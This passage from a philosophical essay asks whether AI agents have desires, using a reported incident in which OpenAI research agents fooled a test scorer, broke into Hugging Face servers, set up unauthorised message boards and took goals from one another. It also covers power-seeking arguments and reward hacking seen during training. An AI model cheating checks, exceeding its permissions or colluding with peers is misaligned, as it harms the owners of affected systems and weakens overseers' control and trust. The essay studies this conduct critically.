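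One possible remedy is to give the agent a third option, reporting that the task is impossible. If a correct report earns 30 and the agent has a 40% chance of success outside the limit, crossing the limit scores 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 on average, so reporting is the better choice. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

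No term in this calculation represents a felt lack. The 100 is how much success counts when the agent chooses, and the total is the same whether the agent is miserable without success, content, or unable to feel anything. The agents at Hugging Face probably did not do sums like these, but some weighed the same considerations in words. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

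### Whether most goals favour gaining resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted something like this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power, energy or money, so a capable system will try to acquire them unless its designers prevent it. In his example, even a robot built only to play chess would try to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its chess. Omohundro says outright that a computer could want something, which Hill calls a rare exception among people who predict runaway AI. Thorstad summarizes the general claim in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*: a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it.

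The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asks what a rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. Such an agent is roughly as likely to prefer an outcome in which it has few resources as one in which it has many, so rationality does not generally lead it to seek more. Gallow does find that such agents lean somewhat towards choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open later, and preserve the desires they already have. He thinks these tendencies at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

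This is a good objection to claims about most possible goals, but it matters less for actual AI agents, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train agents to finish difficult tasks, and login details and computing power are useful for many of them. Two thirds of the agents in METR's analysis were interested in getting such things. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group.

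However, the attack is not good evidence that AI agents seek power without limit. The agent that organised much of the work on fooling the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace the software it had to hack with an easier version. When other agents found no connection between the two, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, though METR notes that its records end soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would still have had a reason to stay in Hugging Face's systems. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that "goal-directedness" is a vague term, and that the kind favoured by training and economic pressure may not imply a "zealous drive to control the universe".

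### How far training changes the tendency

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and named four behaviours that contributed to it. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been running its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It said this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety.

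OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the research model had become more inclined to cheat and to probe its surroundings as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice social media site that offered no way to do so. The agent discovered that it could take control of the computer, changed the time that way and received its reward. The reward made it more likely to do similar things in future, just as winning made AlphaGo more likely to repeat the moves it had played.

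OpenAI also found that the agents' overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during one training run, but that more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Training could also weaken these tendencies. OpenAI says it is building exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their original task and permissions even when they find exposed login details or encounter persuasive peers.

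Training might make an agent count crossing a limit more heavily against an action, or count success less heavily in its favor. It might also keep the agent from thinking of crossing the limit at all, just as most shoppers never think of stealing and so never weigh the penalty for it.

The agents' behavior also depended on the test conditions. The longer OpenAI let agents work on their ExploitGym tasks, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get.

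### Did the agents want anything?

On an action-based theory, the agents wanted to pass the test, and the case for this is stronger than it was for Isabella and her party. They pursued the goal for days and changed their plans when something failed. When OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped out an earlier message board, agents built a new one by a different method within days. Butlin doubted that language agents have desires partly because their goals are isolated from each other, but some of these agents weighed passing against ethical concerns and the needs of the group. His doubt still has some force, since a single "GO" from a stranger overcame one agent's reluctance.

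A sceptic can reply that the agents only executed a goal that people had set. The philosopher Tom Cochrane says in Information Age that genuine agents have goals in order to promote things they care about, and that a system whose goals depend on the people behind it is not an agent in this sense. Hill gives the example of a printer that keeps producing blank pages, which nobody supposes is driven to use up all the paper. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

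The printer and the worm are poor comparisons because each repeats a fixed routine, whereas the agents kept finding new ways to reach the same result. It is also unclear whose goal the agents were carrying out. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and an agent that fakes a pass defeats that purpose. The sceptic can reply that people did cause the agents to aim at passing, even if they did not intend the result. This may make passing an imposed purpose in Shea's sense, but an imposed purpose can still conflict with what the people who imposed it want.

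A more modest view is that saying such agents "want" things is a good way to predict what they will do. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, takes this view from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses the word for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers says he does not mean felt urges, and puts the probability that AI has wants in his sense at "basically 100%". Cheung compares this to saying that a cat wants to come in because it is scratching at the door. We can correctly predict what the cat will do when the door opens without settling what it feels.

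### What would tell these views apart

Researchers could test what the agents were aiming at by repeating the exercise on a properly isolated network and telling some of them that the scorer accepts any correct flag. If those agents wanted only to pass, they should submit the flag and stop. If they kept breaking into systems, then helping the group or collecting access had become a goal in itself. One agent in July had already noticed a similar shift, writing that "we've diverged" from the original task.

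To find out whether the agents only execute people's goals, researchers could cancel the task halfway through. If an agent continued anyway, it would be hard to describe it as carrying out anyone else's wishes. Stopping would show less, because an employee who badly wants to finish a project may also stop when her manager cancels it. Researchers could also reword the task and check whether the same internal state still guides the agent's choices. On Fodor's theory, that would be evidence of a real goal. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the model that led the attack. METR's team could not question it, and OpenAI has since cut off access even for its own researchers.

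No experiment of this kind can show whether the agents wanted to pass or whether "want" is merely a useful word for predicting what they do. For an interpretive theorist such as Dennett, these two views are nearly the same. Someone who disagrees has a different theory of desire, and more data about the agents would not settle that disagreement. Whether the model was playing a hacker also makes no difference here, because the character it played broke into real servers.

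### Whether premise 5 can be saved

According to premise 5, only a being with desires has a motive to cross a limit. If the agents wanted to pass the test, their behavior is consistent with this premise. But step 4, that artificial systems desire nothing, is then false, so the argument from lack still fails. The same is true if saying the agents "wanted" to pass is only a way to predict their behavior, provided that "desire" in the argument also has this weaker meaning.

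The sceptic's view is more promising for a defender of the argument, because step 4 can be true if the agents only executed a goal. But on that view, about 700 agents crossed a limit without desiring anything, and many of them first wrote down that it was a limit and what they could gain by crossing it. If that counts as having a motive, premise 5 is false.

The defender can still say that the agents' behaviour had causes but no motives, like the printer's. This saves premise 5 and the conclusion that artificial systems have no motive to cross a limit. But that conclusion would then have been true of the agents even while they were inside Hugging Face's servers, so it gives no reason to expect that such a system will stay within its limits.
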